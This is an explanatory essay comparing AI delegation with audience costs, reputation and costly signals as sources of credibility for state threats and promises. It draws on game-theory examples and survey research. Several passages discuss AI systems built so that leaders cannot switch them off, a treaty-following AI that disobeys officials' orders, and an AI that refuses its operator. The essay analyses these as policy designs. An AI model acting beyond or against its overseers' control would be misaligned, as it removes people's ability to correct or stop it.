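# AI delegation and the credibility of state commitments, compared with audience costs, reputation and costly signals

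## What makes a state's commitment credible, and what a machine would change

A credible commitment is a threat or promise that others believe a state will carry out. Deterrence, alliances and arms treaties all depend on this belief, but states have trouble creating it because no court can make them keep their word, and a government that makes a commitment today may have good reason to break it later. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces remedies for this problem back to the Greek city-states of the fifth century BCE, which swore oaths to each other and exchanged hostages when oaths no longer sufficed. Modern governments make public pledges, sign treaties, station troops abroad and protect their reputation, which is what other states infer from their past conduct about how they will act in the future.

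AI delegation is a newer proposal. A state gives an AI system the power to carry out its commitment, or to refuse to breach it, so that execution depends on the system rather than on a later human decision. The result is a machine-held commitment. A well-known fictional example is Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which a computer sets off a doomsday machine when it detects an attack, and no human can stop it. The economist Thomas Schelling, who advised Kubrick on nuclear weapons, had by then spent years studying how a state can make others believe a threat they would otherwise doubt. Whether a machine would help a real state depends on why others doubt that state.

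### Two reasons for disbelief

If two states agreed on how a war would end, they could settle on those terms at once and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Anyone who thinks that rational states go to war therefore has to explain why they don't settle. Fearon (1995) gave two main answers in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and they also explain why threats and promises fail to convince.

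One reason a state's commitment may not be believed is private information. A government knows how much it cares about an issue and how well its army is likely to fight, while other governments don't, and they know it has a motive to exaggerate. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a Russia with no intention of fighting would have said much the same thing. Fearon models this problem with one state that decides how much to take from another, after the second has announced what it would fight for. If the second state loses nothing by making the announcement, the first takes the same amount whatever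 it hears, because the second would choose whichever words led the first to take least, however willing it was to fight.

The other answer is time inconsistency, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. The state will later have reason to change its mind, even if everyone understands everyone else's motives now. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner is willing to swear never to inform on him, but the oath is worthless because the prisoner will have every reason to talk once he is free. Both would gain from a promise that the kidnapper could believe.

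In Fearon's version between states, a rising power would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, so that nobody attacks it while it is weak, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. In his model, it can concede everything in dispute now and still fail to prevent war if the coming shift in power is large relative to the declining state's costs of war. The declining state cannot commit either. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not decline and it would not need to attack now.

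It matters which of Fearon's two causes of war is at work, because better information removes only one of them. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, the British government understood him better, and war became more likely because the government now saw that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. Powell traces preventive wars, preemptive attacks and disputes over strategic territory to large, rapid shifts in power. Some writers expect AI to produce such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes to the race for superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem.

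### A threat in numbers

A small game with invented payoffs makes both problems precise. A challenger decides whether to seize something a defender holds. If the challenger does, the defender either gives way or fights.

| Outcome | Defender | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | 0 |
| Challenge, and the defender gives way | −10 | +10 |
| Challenge, and the defender fights | −100 | −100 |

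The defender announces that it will fight if challenged. Once the challenge comes, however, it would lose 10 by giving way and 100 by fighting, so it gives way. The challenger can predict this, so it expects to gain 10 and challenges. The threat alone is not credible, although the defender would have lost nothing if the challenger had believed it.

The defender can attach a penalty, F, to backing down. It then loses 10 + F by backing down and 100 by fighting, so it fights only if F exceeds 90. If the challenger can measure it, a penalty of 80 is worse than none, because the defender still backs down and loses 90 instead of 10.

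The challenger's side of the calculation is much less demanding, because even a small chance of a fight can deter it. If the challenger puts that chance at p, it expects 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, which is negative once p passes 1/11, about 9 percent. A penalty of unknown size will therefore deter the challenger if it sees a better than 1 in 11 chance that the penalty is above 90.

Private information enters the example with a second kind of defender, a resolute one, which the challenger cannot tell from the first. A resolute defender would lose 150 by giving way and 100 by fighting, so it would fight. If the challenger thinks that more than 1 in 11 defenders are resolute, it does not challenge, even without hearing a threat. If it thinks that 1 in 20 are, it challenges, and when it meets a resolute defender both sides lose 100 because of a misunderstanding that neither can clear up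 by talking.

### Giving up the choice

Schelling's remedy for an empty threat was to give up the option of backing down. In bargaining, he wrote, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and a party that visibly cannot concede leaves the concession to the other side. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory, then seeing it in practice throughout his years of negotiating foreign aid.

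In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying "$16,000 is my limit" achieves nothing. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The limit is then real, and he only has to show the seller the contract. This works only if the seller can see the bet and the buyer cannot get out of it.

The second requirement is the harder one to meet, as Schelling saw. The seller can offer whoever holds the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. This is an example of revocation, which means switching off, altering, replacing or bypassing whatever holds the commitment. The incentive to revoke is strongest when a threat has just failed. In the game, once the challenger has acted, the defender prefers −10 to −100 and the challenger prefers +10 to −100, so both now want the defender to give way. An enemy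 who foresees this will look for the loophole in advance. Schelling concluded that a threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in its execution.

Some of Schelling's illustrations are already simple machines. A time lock on a bank vault protects the clerk, because a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open the door. Some trucks carried a sign saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. Schelling thought it remarkable that nations lack any simple, universal way to make a binding commitment, and that most of the ways they try are ambiguous or unsure. In principle, a machine that nobody could overrule would fill that gap.

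Binding would also carry a risk. In the game, a defender that cannot give way loses 100 instead of 10 if the challenge comes anyway, perhaps because the challenger misread the signal or had bound itself first. If q is the chance of that, a bound defender loses 100q on average, while an unbound one loses 10 for certain. Binding is therefore the better choice only if q is below 1 in 10. Reiter argues that leaders fear this danger, which he calls the wrong war, so much that they seldom tie their hands, and that no state has tried to gain credibility by giving a computer the ability to start a war. If he is right, automatic commitments are scarce more because leaders do not want them than because engineers have not been able to build them.

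### Four kinds of costly signal

States that will not give up a choice altogether can still attach costs to it. A costly signal is an action that a bluffer is less willing to take because of its cost. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) classifies these signals by when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the state does afterwards. Earlier work, following Fearon, recognised only two kinds: sunk costs, which a state incurs now and never recovers, and tying hands, which makes it costly or impossible to break a commitment later. Quek's classification adds two more.

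| Kind | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example | Rated credibility at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public threat that voters will punish a leader for dropping | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Installment | Later | No | Running the base year after year | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
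| Reducible | Now | Yes: the state offsets the cost by keeping its word | Bomb shelters, which lower the cost of a war if it comes | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public commitment, and they are the standard case of tying hands. Real signals usually combine more than one kind of cost. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's blockade was expensive to maintain (an installment cost) and publicly announced (an audience cost). The evacuation of American families from the base at Guantanamo was a reducible cost, since it would have reduced American losses in a war.

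In the game, whether a cost depends on the defender's later conduct matters more than when it is incurred. If the ordinary defender sinks a cost of 20, giving way comes to 30 in total and fighting to 120, so it still gives way. An installment cost of the same size would not change that choice either. Such costs can, however, separate the two kinds of defender. Spending 20 makes no sense for the ordinary defender, which would save only 10 by deterring the challenge, but it does for the resolute one, which would save 100. Costs that depend on later conduct can change the choice itself. A penalty above 90 for giving way does so, and so can a reducible cost. If the defender pays 95 in advance and recovers it only by fighting, giving way comes to 105 and fighting to 100. Sunk and installment costs can therefore help with private information, but time inconsistency requires a penalty or a reducible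 cost.

The scores in the table come from survey experiments that Quek ran with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Respondents read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and were told how much the signal cost X on a scale from 0 to 10. They then rated how likely X was to follow through on a scale from 0 to 6. A low cost did not raise ratings for sunk, tied-hands or installment signals. A high cost raised ratings for sunk and tied-hands signals, but the rise for installment signals over a costless signal was too small to distinguish from chance. Only reducible costs raised ratings at both levels.

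The last result deserves some caution because the wording of each scenario evidently affected the scores. A cost of zero is the same thing in all four experiments, yet the zero-cost scores range from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than the whole effect of tying hands. Scores for reducible costs start lowest and rise most, but at the high cost they are level with those for tied hands. The respondents were also members of the public judging two countries without names or histories. Quek designed the experiments this way deliberately, but it leaves open how a foreign ministry would interpret the same signals.

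Sunk costs also distinguish honest states from bluffers only if the honest states have more to gain. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. In this case, an aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack in the meantime, so it would match any sunk or installment cost and wait. Patell and Guest see more hope in reducible costs, if anyone can make them large enough, and in "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps taken now that make a later action impossible rather than just costly. One candidate is an AI system that would refuse to help threaten a rival's survival, even if its operator asked.

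### What a machine would change

That refusing system is a case of AI delegation, in which a state makes an AI system responsible for keeping a promise, which might concern a border or a fishing quota. Much of the writing on AI and signals does not cover delegation. A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four kinds of cost to promises about AI itself, including public pledges to test AI models, licensing rules for algorithms and accounting for chips in data centres.

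Delegation can take several forms. With an automated threat, the system retaliates when a defined trigger occurs, without waiting for an order. A treaty-following AI works for the state and obeys its officials, except where an order would violate a given treaty. The controls on a defence-only weapon keep it locked except against an attack. Fearon remarks that states could escape the security dilemma, in which one side's arms alarm the other, if they could commit to using their weapons only for defence. With an automatic penalty, the system transfers money or another asset as soon as it registers a breach.

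All of these are aimed at time inconsistency. An automated threat removes the middle row of the payoff table, where the defender gives way, provided that leaders cannot switch the system off. If switching it off lowers their payoff by 5, the threat is equivalent to a penalty of 5, far short of 90. Private information remains, but it now concerns the system's design rather than the leader's resolve, so the other state needs to verify what the system will do and that nobody can revoke it.

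The fair measure of a machine is added credibility, meaning how much more others believe a state that already uses the older tools when it also uses the machine. A state able to build one already has treaties, a reputation, voters and probably troops abroad. Almost any device looks impressive compared with only the bare threat in the game.

Suppose those tools have brought the challenger's estimate of the chance of a fight to 5 percent, and a machine raises it to 12. The estimate is now above the 9 percent threshold, so the machine has deterred a challenge that the older tools would not have. If the machine instead raises the estimate from 20 percent to 60, the commitment becomes much more credible but deters no more challenges, because the challenger was already deterred. If a challenge comes anyway, by mistake or in desperation, and the estimates are accurate, a fight is three times as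 likely as it was without the machine. The source of the belief also matters. If rivals trust the leaders to leave the system running only because those leaders have sworn to their voters that they will, the credibility comes from audience costs, and the same oath might have worked without the machine.

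## Audience costs and reputation

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s over how much a leader's promise to voters adds to the credibility of a threat. Most of the evidence for audience costs comes from surveys, while critics rely mostly on the history of real crises.

### How a public threat could bind a leader

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) treats a crisis as a contest of endurance. Two governments confront each other in public over something they both want. At each moment, either leader can attack, back down or let the confrontation continue. A leader who backs down loses the thing in dispute and also incurs an audience cost. The first loss is the same whenever the leader backs down, while the audience cost grows as the confrontation goes on.

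Leaders who never meant to fight do best to retreat early, while retreating does them little damage. As the bluffers retreat, the opponent has more reason to think that a government still in the contest would fight. Suppose that 1 defender in 20 is resolute, as in the game in the previous section, and that the challenger gives up once it puts the chance of a fight above about 9 percent. If 10 of the 19 other defenders retreat in the first week, the resolute one is among the 10 that remain. The challenger then puts the chance of a fight at 10 percent and gives up.

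The growing penalty for backing down can also make a bluffing leader willing to fight. The ordinary defender in that game would fight only if the penalty exceeded 90. If it grows by 30 a week, it passes 90 in the fourth week, and if it grows by 10, in the tenth. An opponent who sees that a leader now prefers fighting to backing down should concede. But if both leaders reach that point before either has learned enough about the other, they fight a war that neither wanted at the start.

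In principle, public threats help with both private information and time inconsistency. Fearon concluded from the model that once a crisis has begun, the outcome depends on which government has higher audience costs. Which side is stronger or cares more no longer matters directly, because both governments took that into account when they entered the crisis. Fearon expected democracies to have the advantage in audience costs.

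### What voters punish

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters would impose such a cost. Tomz described an invented crisis to respondents in American opinion surveys. Some read that the president had stayed out of it, and others that the president had threatened force and then backed down. Approval was lower after the empty threat under a wide range of conditions, and the gap grew with the level of escalation. Asked why they disapproved, respondents tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence.

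The result holds outside the United States, though the effect looks smaller than it first did. In early 2023, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with about 2,000 people in each of seven countries: Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States (*The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, 2024). An empty threat lowered approval in all seven, by between 0.29 points on their scale in India and 0.91 in Germany. Their meta-analysis of the seven samples put the average fall at 0.66 points, about half the 1.36 in the original American study. They designed the project to test the direction of the effect, not its size, so the smaller average only suggests that the early estimate was too high.

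None of this shows what people are punishing. A president who threatens force and backs down differs from one who stays out both in making the threat and in not carrying it out. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separate a belligerence cost, which voters impose for making the threat, from an inconsistency cost, which they impose for saying one thing and doing another. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with a third president, who makes the threat and carries it out.

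Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 percent of the public approve of a president who stays out of a conflict, 48 percent approve of one who makes a threat and follows through, and 35 percent approve of one who makes a threat and backs down. Approval is 25 points lower for backing down than for staying out, but the president loses 12 of those points by making the threat, whatever happens next. This belligerence cost works like a sunk cost. Only the other 13 points, which the president loses by backing down, tie the president's hands. The split also depends on the audience, since hawks object more to inconsistency and doves to belligerence.

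In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), Nomikos and Sambanis argue that the earlier surveys also measured anger at incompetence, meaning a leader's failure to get the outcome people wanted, and they find that this was the larger component. Their finding further reduces the part of the audience cost that binds leaders to their threats, because a leader could face much of the measured disapproval simply for losing, without having threatened anyone.

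Even a real inconsistency cost may be smaller than the political cost of going to war. Trager notes in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz showed audience costs exist but did not compare them with the political cost of fighting. A president who would lose 13 points by backing down and 20 by fighting an unpopular war still has a domestic reason to back down.

The evidence is thinner still for promises not to act. If voters care about consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy and colleagues, 2015) found that they do, though less than they punish a leader for backing down. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repetition of the experiment in July and August 2021. Respondents again punished leaders who dropped a threat, but a leader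 who promised to stay out and then went in received no less support than one who behaved consistently. Patell and Guest also find it unclear whether American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States seemed to gain by it.

### What happened in real crises

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for this kind of punishment in crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They chose cases that should have favoured Fearon's theory because a democracy had issued a clear ultimatum or the public was talking about national honour.

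The clearest ultimatum came in the Suez crisis of 1956. Egypt nationalised the canal in July, and Israel invaded Egypt at the end of October under a secret plan with Britain and France. Britain and France then gave both armies 12 hours to withdraw from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but declared a ceasefire on 6 November after the United States threatened to cut Britain off from credit.

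By Fearon's logic, the British public should have punished the prime minister, Anthony Eden, heavily for accepting the ceasefire. But when pollsters asked Britons in September 1956 about sending Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops, 49 percent disapproved and 34 percent approved. Shortly after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with the way Eden had handled the situation. In December, 53 percent thought it had been right to accept the ceasefire, and 34 percent thought the operation should have continued. The opposition Labour Party did attack Eden, but for using force, not for stopping. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with the prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29 percent in July 1956 to 39 percent the following March.

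Jimmy Carter lost support over the American hostages in Iran, but the timing does not fit the explanation that voters punished him for an empty threat. By January 1980, 58 percent of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action. He threatened force to secure the hostages' release only in April, partly because the public was pressing him to. Voters who had wanted a tougher policy all along had reason to turn against a weak president whether or not he had made an empty threat.

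Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders rarely make threats that would bind them. They cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's 1977 study of twentieth-century crises, which found no case in which a threat created a commitment the government did not already have. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" but left open when, where and how they would respond. When they wanted to retreat, they could say that the opponent had not quite done what they had warned against, that a boycott counted as carrying out the threat, or that the real response was still to come.

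The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to much the same verdict in *Audience Costs* (2012), after studying about a dozen crises between great powers.

Defenders of the theory have good reason to expect few recorded cases of leaders being punished for bluffing, because sensible leaders do not bluff when the penalty is high. Snyder and Borghard answer that a threat works only if the leader runs some risk of punishment, and that leaders are sometimes caught bluffing. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls audience costs decisive, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect, because a handful of crises does not include the threats that leaders decided not to make. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, by Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), tries to address this problem by estimating audience costs from the record of real disputes, whereas earlier researchers mostly used a proxy such as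 regime type.

Suez also fits a different account of how voters affect a threat's credibility. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argues that a democracy's threat is credible when the opposition party supports it, because other states can then see that the country is united. The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but an adviser later recalled that he dropped the plan after watching films of a huge anti-war rally in London. In this case, Eden's accountability to the public made the British threat weaker.

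### Whether the other side notices

An audience cost affects a rival's behaviour only if the rival knows about it. Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban Missile Crisis is one of Fearon's motivating examples, but according to Trachtenberg, Nikita Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously during the crisis.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, reversed Tomz's experiment to test this. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute in 2035 over an American military base. In half the cases, a foreign leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing when the United States refused to leave. In the rest, the leader made no threat. The share who thought that the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. So people on the receiving end of a threat can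 work out that a foreign leader will lose approval at home for bluffing, at least when researchers ask them to think about it.

Takei and colleagues found no sign of Fearon's democratic advantage. The expected fall in approval was 27.1 points when the foreign state was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Making the threat raised the share of respondents who expected an attack by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

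Respondents may be right not to see a large difference. *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes* (Smetana 2025) reports a survey experiment in which Russians also disapproved of empty threats. The effect was significantly stronger among opponents of the leadership than among its supporters, so an autocrat may lose the most approval from the people whose approval matters least. Elites are usually the more dangerous audience for such a leader. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as high as those of democracies, provided that elites have the motive and the means to punish the leader together and foreign governments can see this.

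A one-party state with a watchful politburo may therefore have this tool already, and a machine would have to improve on it.

### Reputation

Audience costs are easy to confuse with reputation, because voters often care about their country's standing abroad. Weeks before Eden's ultimatum, the *Manchester Guardian* considered the loss of Western prestige a worse consequence of the Suez Canal's nationalisation than the loss of the canal itself. Snyder and Borghard count this as a concern with national honour, which a leader can damage without making a threat.

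Governments have fought wars partly to protect their reputations, but two books concluded that other states pay little attention to those reputations. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied how statesmen explained one another's behaviour in crises before the First World War. He argued that people attribute an adversary's conduct to its character only when they dislike that conduct. If an adversary stands firm, they see a resolute state, but if it gives way, they say that circumstances forced it to. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but hardly ever lose one, so it has much less reason to fight for it.

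Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied what decision-makers said when they judged whether a threat was serious. He compared two explanations for their judgements: the threatening state's past behaviour, and its present power and interests. His cases were German views of Britain and France before the Second World War, and Western views of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In each case, he found that power and interests mostly explained the judgements. Khrushchev issued ultimatums over Berlin and let the deadlines pass, yet Western governments continued to take Soviet threats seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

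In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo used statistics on militarised disputes to test whether a state that had backed down was more likely to face a new challenge afterwards, and found that it was. Their objection to the earlier books resembles the defence of audience costs. A crisis begins only after somebody has decided to challenge a state, so if a firm reputation discourages challenges, the records of what leaders said during crises will miss that effect.

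The findings are compatible if reputation affects whether a state is challenged, while power and interests matter most once it has been. But the statistics could also reflect weakness or lack of interest rather than reputation, since a state may back down because it is weak or cares little about the issue, and its rivals may challenge it again for the same reason. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo try to control for such differences, but no data set measures everything a foreign ministry knows.

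Treaties depend heavily on audience costs and reputation. Reiter explains that, on the usual account, a government that abandons an ally suffers politically at home and damages its reputation abroad. The damage is greater for a state with many allies, since all of them will reconsider how far they can trust it. In this respect, a treaty puts a promise in a form that many people can later check.

Surveys support at least the domestic half of this argument. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues cite experiments in 13 NATO countries in which a formal alliance raised public support for going to war to defend the country under attack. Their own project also repeated a test of whether learning that international law forbids torture reduces people's support for it. Support fell in all seven countries, clearly in five and at the edge of statistical significance in the other two. A treaty therefore seems to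 change what voters want from their government, apart from whether they would punish it for inconsistency. Given what happened at Suez, this may bind a government more reliably than the threat of punishment does.

### A machine compared with a public and a record

Voters or other states can hold a government to its word only if they are willing to punish a breach, the punishment outweighs what the government gains by the breach, and they will have a later chance to inflict it. Any of these conditions can be missing. British voters in 1956 had no wish to punish Eden. A survey penalty of 13 points may be small compared with the losses from a war. A leader in a final term has no election left to lose, and foreign governments can punish a broken promise only if they deal with that government again.

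A machine-held commitment that nobody could revoke would not depend on audience costs or reputation. The system would carry out the threat even if the public had lost interest and the leader was about to retire. The commitment would also survive a change of government, after which reputation is a weaker guide. Patell and Guest observe that a country's decision-makers are replaced and that those who stay may change their aims, so a record of restraint is limited evidence about the next administration.

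Most leaders, however, would want to keep an off switch, and the usual requirements for audience costs would then apply to its use. If Eden had announced in October 1956 that a machine would send in the troops if Egypt defied him, and had then turned it off on 6 November, most Britons would have approved, judging by the polls. Voters who prefer retreat to war will not punish a leader for turning the machine off, and a state whose threat is already hard to believe is likely to have such voters.

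Where the public does support the commitment, a machine could make audience costs larger. Its designers have to state in advance what counts as a breach, what the system will do and how soon. That removes most of the ambiguity that leaders now use to back down. Eden could have argued that a token landing met the terms of the ultimatum, but a government that disables a system on the day its trigger occurs has plainly gone back on its word, provided that people can see it happen. Part of the added credibility would come from the precise wording, which a leader could also get by publishing equally precise terms without the machine. However, the crises that Snyder and Borghard reviewed suggest that leaders almost never want to commit themselves that precisely.

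When a government keeps a promise it could have broken, others have some reason to trust it the next time. If an AI system left the government no choice, they learn only that the system worked. A state that delegates its commitments may therefore build less of a reputation for honesty and need the system more over time. The system also has to establish its own record. Nobody will have seen a new one respond to a real trigger, and after a major update rivals may doubt that the old version's behaviour is a good guide to the new one's.

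How much a machine could add to a state's credibility also depends on who is right about reputation. If Press is right, a good record adds little, so reputation is a weak alternative to the machine. But rivals would then presumably judge the machine as they judge other threats, by asking whether the state has the power and the interest to leave it running. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, a state known for standing firm already deters some of its challengers. States that have backed down before would then have the most to gain from delegation, but their promises not to switch the machine off would also be the hardest to believe.

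### Who gets the blame

Delegating decisions to AI could even reduce audience costs, because a leader could blame the AI system. Leaders already try to share responsibility with other people. In *Offsetting Audience Costs*, Troitskiy (2026) describes how the Kremlin bargained with powerful Russians before and during the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, partly to settle who would be accountable for risky decisions. According to Troitskiy, this offset some of the audience costs the leadership would face if the war went badly.

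A leader who revokes a machine-held threat could excuse the decision by saying that the system had misread the situation, and few voters could check this. Snyder and Borghard cite survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when a president could point to new information that made backing down sensible. A misreading by the system would count as such information, so the excuse could greatly reduce the threat's credibility. In the earlier game, a penalty of 95 is enough to make the ordinary defender fight. If blaming a software fault halves the penalty, the defender backs down, and a rival who expects the excuse will not believe the threat.

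If an automated threat works as designed and starts a war, a leader who can disown the decision may face less punishment at home. This makes leaders more willing to install such systems, but it does not weaken the threat, because the system has already acted by then. The same excuse might help a leader keep a promise of restraint. A president under pressure from hawks could say that the AI will not carry out an attack that a treaty forbids, much as a clerk can say that the vault has a time lock.

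Foreign governments may be less willing to accept the excuse that the machine was at fault. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments on American national security experts. In one comparison, the experts thought an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more when the rival's weapon was AI-enabled than when only human operators were involved. A government that blames the machine when speaking to its own voters could therefore make matters worse with the state it has harmed. However, the experts were all American and were reacting to hypothetical cases, and a real government would also have to weigh the danger of escalation.

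In March 2026, what appears to have been an American strike hit an Iranian elementary school and killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls. Blame for the strike has been disputed since. Crootof (2026) notes that the United States called earlier mistaken strikes in Afghanistan a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake", and expects a similar phrase once the investigation into this one is complete. Such phrases don't identify anyone as responsible, and if AI did play a part in the strike, voters have another possible culprit besides their leaders.

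The case concerns the choice of a target within a war. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) is about the earlier decision to go to war and AI's growing part in it. In another result relevant to that decision, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that their experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. Many plans for AI delegation would probably have the system report a breach and leave the final order to an official. If officials hesitate more over a machine's report than over an analyst's, a threat that relies on such a system could be less credible than one that involves no AI.

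## Sunk costs, hostages and escrow

Voters and foreign governments decide whether to punish a breach only after it happens. A government that wants rivals to believe it before then can spend resources now, or hand over something it will lose if it breaks its word.

### What a sunk cost reveals

The purest sunk cost would be burning money in public. This would not change a government's later choice between fighting and backing down, but it could show a rival how much the government cared, as long as a bluffer would not burn as much.

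*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares sunk costs with tied hands in two versions of a game. As Quek describes the game, the defender chooses how large a signal to send, and the challenger sees it and decides whether to challenge. If challenged, the defender fights or gives way.

In Fearon's analysis, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

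A slight extension of the game from the first section shows how all three can be true at once. Every defender loses 100 by fighting. Ordinary defenders lose only 10 by giving way, while resolute ones, who make up 1 in 20, lose 150. Most challengers stay away if they see more than about a 9 percent chance of a fight, but 8 percent are desperate and attack however likely they think a fight is.

| Defender's signal | Average loss, ordinary defender | Average loss, resolute defender | Wars per 1,000 crises |
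|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| A sunk cost of 10 | 10 (does not pay it) | 18 | 4 |
| A penalty above 90 for giving way | 8 | 8 | 80 |

Without a signal, every challenger attacks, because only 5 percent of defenders would fight. In 1,000 crises, the 50 defenders who would fight all end up at war.

A sunk cost of 10 separates the two kinds of defender. The ordinary defender would save 10 by deterring a challenge, but only in the 92 percent of cases where the challenger isn't desperate. Its expected saving is therefore 9.2, which is less than the sunk cost, so it doesn't pay. The resolute defender does pay, and then fights only the desperate challengers, which leaves 4 wars.

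A defender incurs the penalty only by giving way, so both kinds of defender adopt it and then fight if challenged. They do better than with the sunk cost because they never incur the penalty. But the ordinary defenders, who would otherwise have given way to a desperate challenger, now go to war, and the number of wars rises to 80.

Bluffing fails in this example because a small penalty or sunk cost looks weak. A resolute defender loses nothing by announcing a very large penalty, since it doesn't intend to give way. If another defender announces a penalty of only 50, the challenger will suspect that it was afraid to go higher. Similarly, an ordinary defender could bear a sunk cost of 5, so a resolute one has to spend more to stand out.

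Fearon acknowledged that this reasoning doesn't seem to apply in every real case. Governments may be unable to choose the size of a signal so freely, and rivals may be unable to measure it. Real signals also have more than one effect. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models military mobilisation, which costs money whatever happens but also raises the chance of winning a war. A state that has mobilised therefore has more reason to fight than before, and in this model bluffing is possible again.

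### Whether states burn money, and whether anyone is convinced

Governments hardly ever seem to send pure sunk-cost signals. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) reviewed the examples in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that a state can better spend its money on forces that improve its chances in a war, or on paying some of the war's costs in advance, and that either may also impress a rival.

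American nuclear weapons in Europe come closer to burning money, because weapons launched from elsewhere could do the same job. Quek cites $384 million for building the specialised facilities to hold them at existing airbases. He estimates that keeping 20 warheads at one base costs about $260 million a year. The construction money cannot be recovered, but a later government could stop the annual payments, so an observer has to guess how long they will continue.

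Some direct evidence of how politicians read such signals comes from a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018). Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the politicians thought a state was, and the public responded to both signals too. The sample was small but unusually well placed. It consisted of 89 current and former members, 64 percent of whom had served on the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee (Kertzer, 2019, *Resolve in international politics*).

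The politicians differed considerably in how credible they found the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained the differences, but their military and political experience did not. Even a very costly signal may therefore convince one foreign minister but not another.

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, reports less encouraging results from three controlled experiments. Participants with more resolve did sink costs to show it, but the people receiving the signal did not give way as the senders expected. The two studies can both be right, because rating a state as more resolved in a survey is easier than conceding something to it, and a signal may raise the rating too little to change what the other side does. In the game, raising the challenger's estimate from 3 percent to 8 percent would not change what the challenger does.

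### Hostages

A hostage is something a state values, placed where it will be lost if the state breaks its word. Unlike a sunk cost, it is returned if the state keeps its word, and it reduces the incentive to cheat. If a ruler would gain 50 by breaking a truce but lose a son worth 80 to him, he should keep the truce.

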